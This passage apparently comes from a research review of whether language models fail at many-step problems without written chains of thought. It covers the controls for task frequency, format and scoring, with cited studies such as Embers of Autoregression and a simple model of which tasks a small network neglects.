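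This is good evidence that models answer many-step problems badly without written reasoning. It doesn't show that serial depth is the reason, because problems with more steps also have more arithmetic and more chances for error. The measure counts two sums as two steps whether the network can do them in parallel or needs the result of the first to do the second. Written reasoning also gives the model more computation of every kind, a confound that Kurtulush acknowledges.

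### Controls for other causes of failure

A failure without a chain has several possible causes besides a serial limit. Each of them has a control that can tell it apart:

| Other possible cause | Control | Result that would favour a serial limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training missed a solution | groups of equal size, with identical training | failure on A5 but not on either solvable group |
| The problem has more operations | the same number of operations, arranged in parallel or in sequence | failure only when they are in sequence |
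| The network has too few positions | as many filler tokens as reasoning tokens | only the reasoning tokens help |
| The task is rare in the data | common and rare versions of one computation | failure on both versions |
| The prompt or answer format confuses the model | short inputs, and intact chains, in the same format | failure only on long inputs without a chain |

Varying the number of steps makes several of these controls more informative, because a serial limit should matter more as the sequence of dependent steps gets longer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested the content of chains this way, training models on grade-school mathematics with either correct or mismatched solution steps. As the number of operations grew, the accuracy of models trained on mismatched steps fell sharply relative to that of models trained on correct steps. The mismatched chains still provided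 extra positions, so the growing gap suggests that solving longer problems depends on the chain's content.

#### Task frequency

A model may do badly at a task simply because it has seen few examples. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with pairs of tasks that need the same computation but differ in how often they appear on the internet. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 1 and 3 are often used as textbook examples. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2.

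No circuit class can account for this, because every shift is a lookup table with 26 rows that a network can apply to all letters at once. The same pattern appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80 per cent accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32 per cent, and the phrase "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order". It sorted numbers into ascending order with 82 per cent accuracy and into descending order with 80 per cent, and those two phrases are about equally common.

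McCoy and colleagues' explanation also belongs to the tradition of rational analysis. Following Anderson, they derive their predictions from a language model's training task, training data and architecture. The architecture, a neural network, makes the model a statistical system, and the task and data determine which statistics it is sensitive to. For example, when the decoding of a sentence is uncertain, a predictor should favour readings that are likely English sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of sentences encoded with a shift of 13 when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that tasks with unlikely answers are harder for a language model, not that it can't do them.

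A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested OpenAI's o1, which writes a hidden chain of thought before it answers. On most tasks, o1 did almost equally well on common and rare versions. The difference between the versions returned when the tasks were harder, for example when all the words to be sorted began with the same letter. For some rare versions, o1 reached the same accuracy but used far more tokens. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 to 92 per cent depending on how likely the answer was.

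The o1 model, which reasons in a written chain, did much better than earlier models on rare tasks that have constant depth, so an improvement from written reasoning doesn't by itself indicate a serial limit. But o1 was also trained differently from the earlier models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chain.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) controlled task frequency directly. They inserted two invented tasks, comparison and modular addition over 100 tokens, into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks.

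A simplified model explains why a small network may ignore a task that it could learn. Suppose a network of width N can store N features, and feature j of task k would reduce that task's loss by λ. If the task makes up a share π of the data, storing the feature lowers the total loss by

u = π · λ

The best network therefore stores the N features with the highest u. Suppose a common task has π = 0.95, a rare one has π = 0.05, and the features of each are worth 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have u = 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the first feature of the rare task has u = 0.05. The best network of width four therefore stores nothing about the rare task, although a separate network of width one could learn that task's most important feature.

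This is an optimality explanation with a hard constraint, but the constraint limits how much the network can store for all tasks together. The data then determine which task it neglects. Training also had an effect that the optimum can't explain. When Huang and colleagues inserted a task's examples in larger batches that were further apart, the models learned the task less well, although its overall frequency was the same. Between batches, small models lost more of what they had learned.

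Frequency in the training data can't explain the differences between the small A5, A4 × Z5 and Z60 networks, because each network trained only on its own group. It may explain the Qwen3 models' failures, since the problems for all three groups used the same invented orientations and the models had probably seen few problems like these.

#### Format and scoring

When Chen and colleagues removed DeepSeek-V3.1's chain of thought but let it write freely, it solved 46 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems. It solved none when the prompt ended with "Thus, the answer is". Free writing lets the model reason in its answer, so only the second figure measures what it can do without intermediate steps. With the chain intact, both formats gave almost the same accuracy, so the forced ending alone didn't cause the failure.

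He and colleagues needed the same control for models that they had trained further with reinforcement learning. Three of the 22 models were equally accurate with the intact chain and after every edit, because their forced answers did not depend on the chain. He and colleagues excluded these three from the comparison.

Scoring can also produce an effect that a theory predicts. Kurtulush expected chains to reduce accuracy on MMLU and ARC, and an early draft reported a large reduction. The scoring program took the first capital letter from A to D in each response as the answer, so it recorded "A" whenever a chain began by listing the options. With correct scoring, the reduction disappeared. A second error left stray markers in the Python code, which made working programs crash and lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's direct score on HumanEval from 62 to 16 per cent. After both corrections,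 the correlation between a benchmark's assigned depth and its gain from a chain fell from 0.85 to 0.66.
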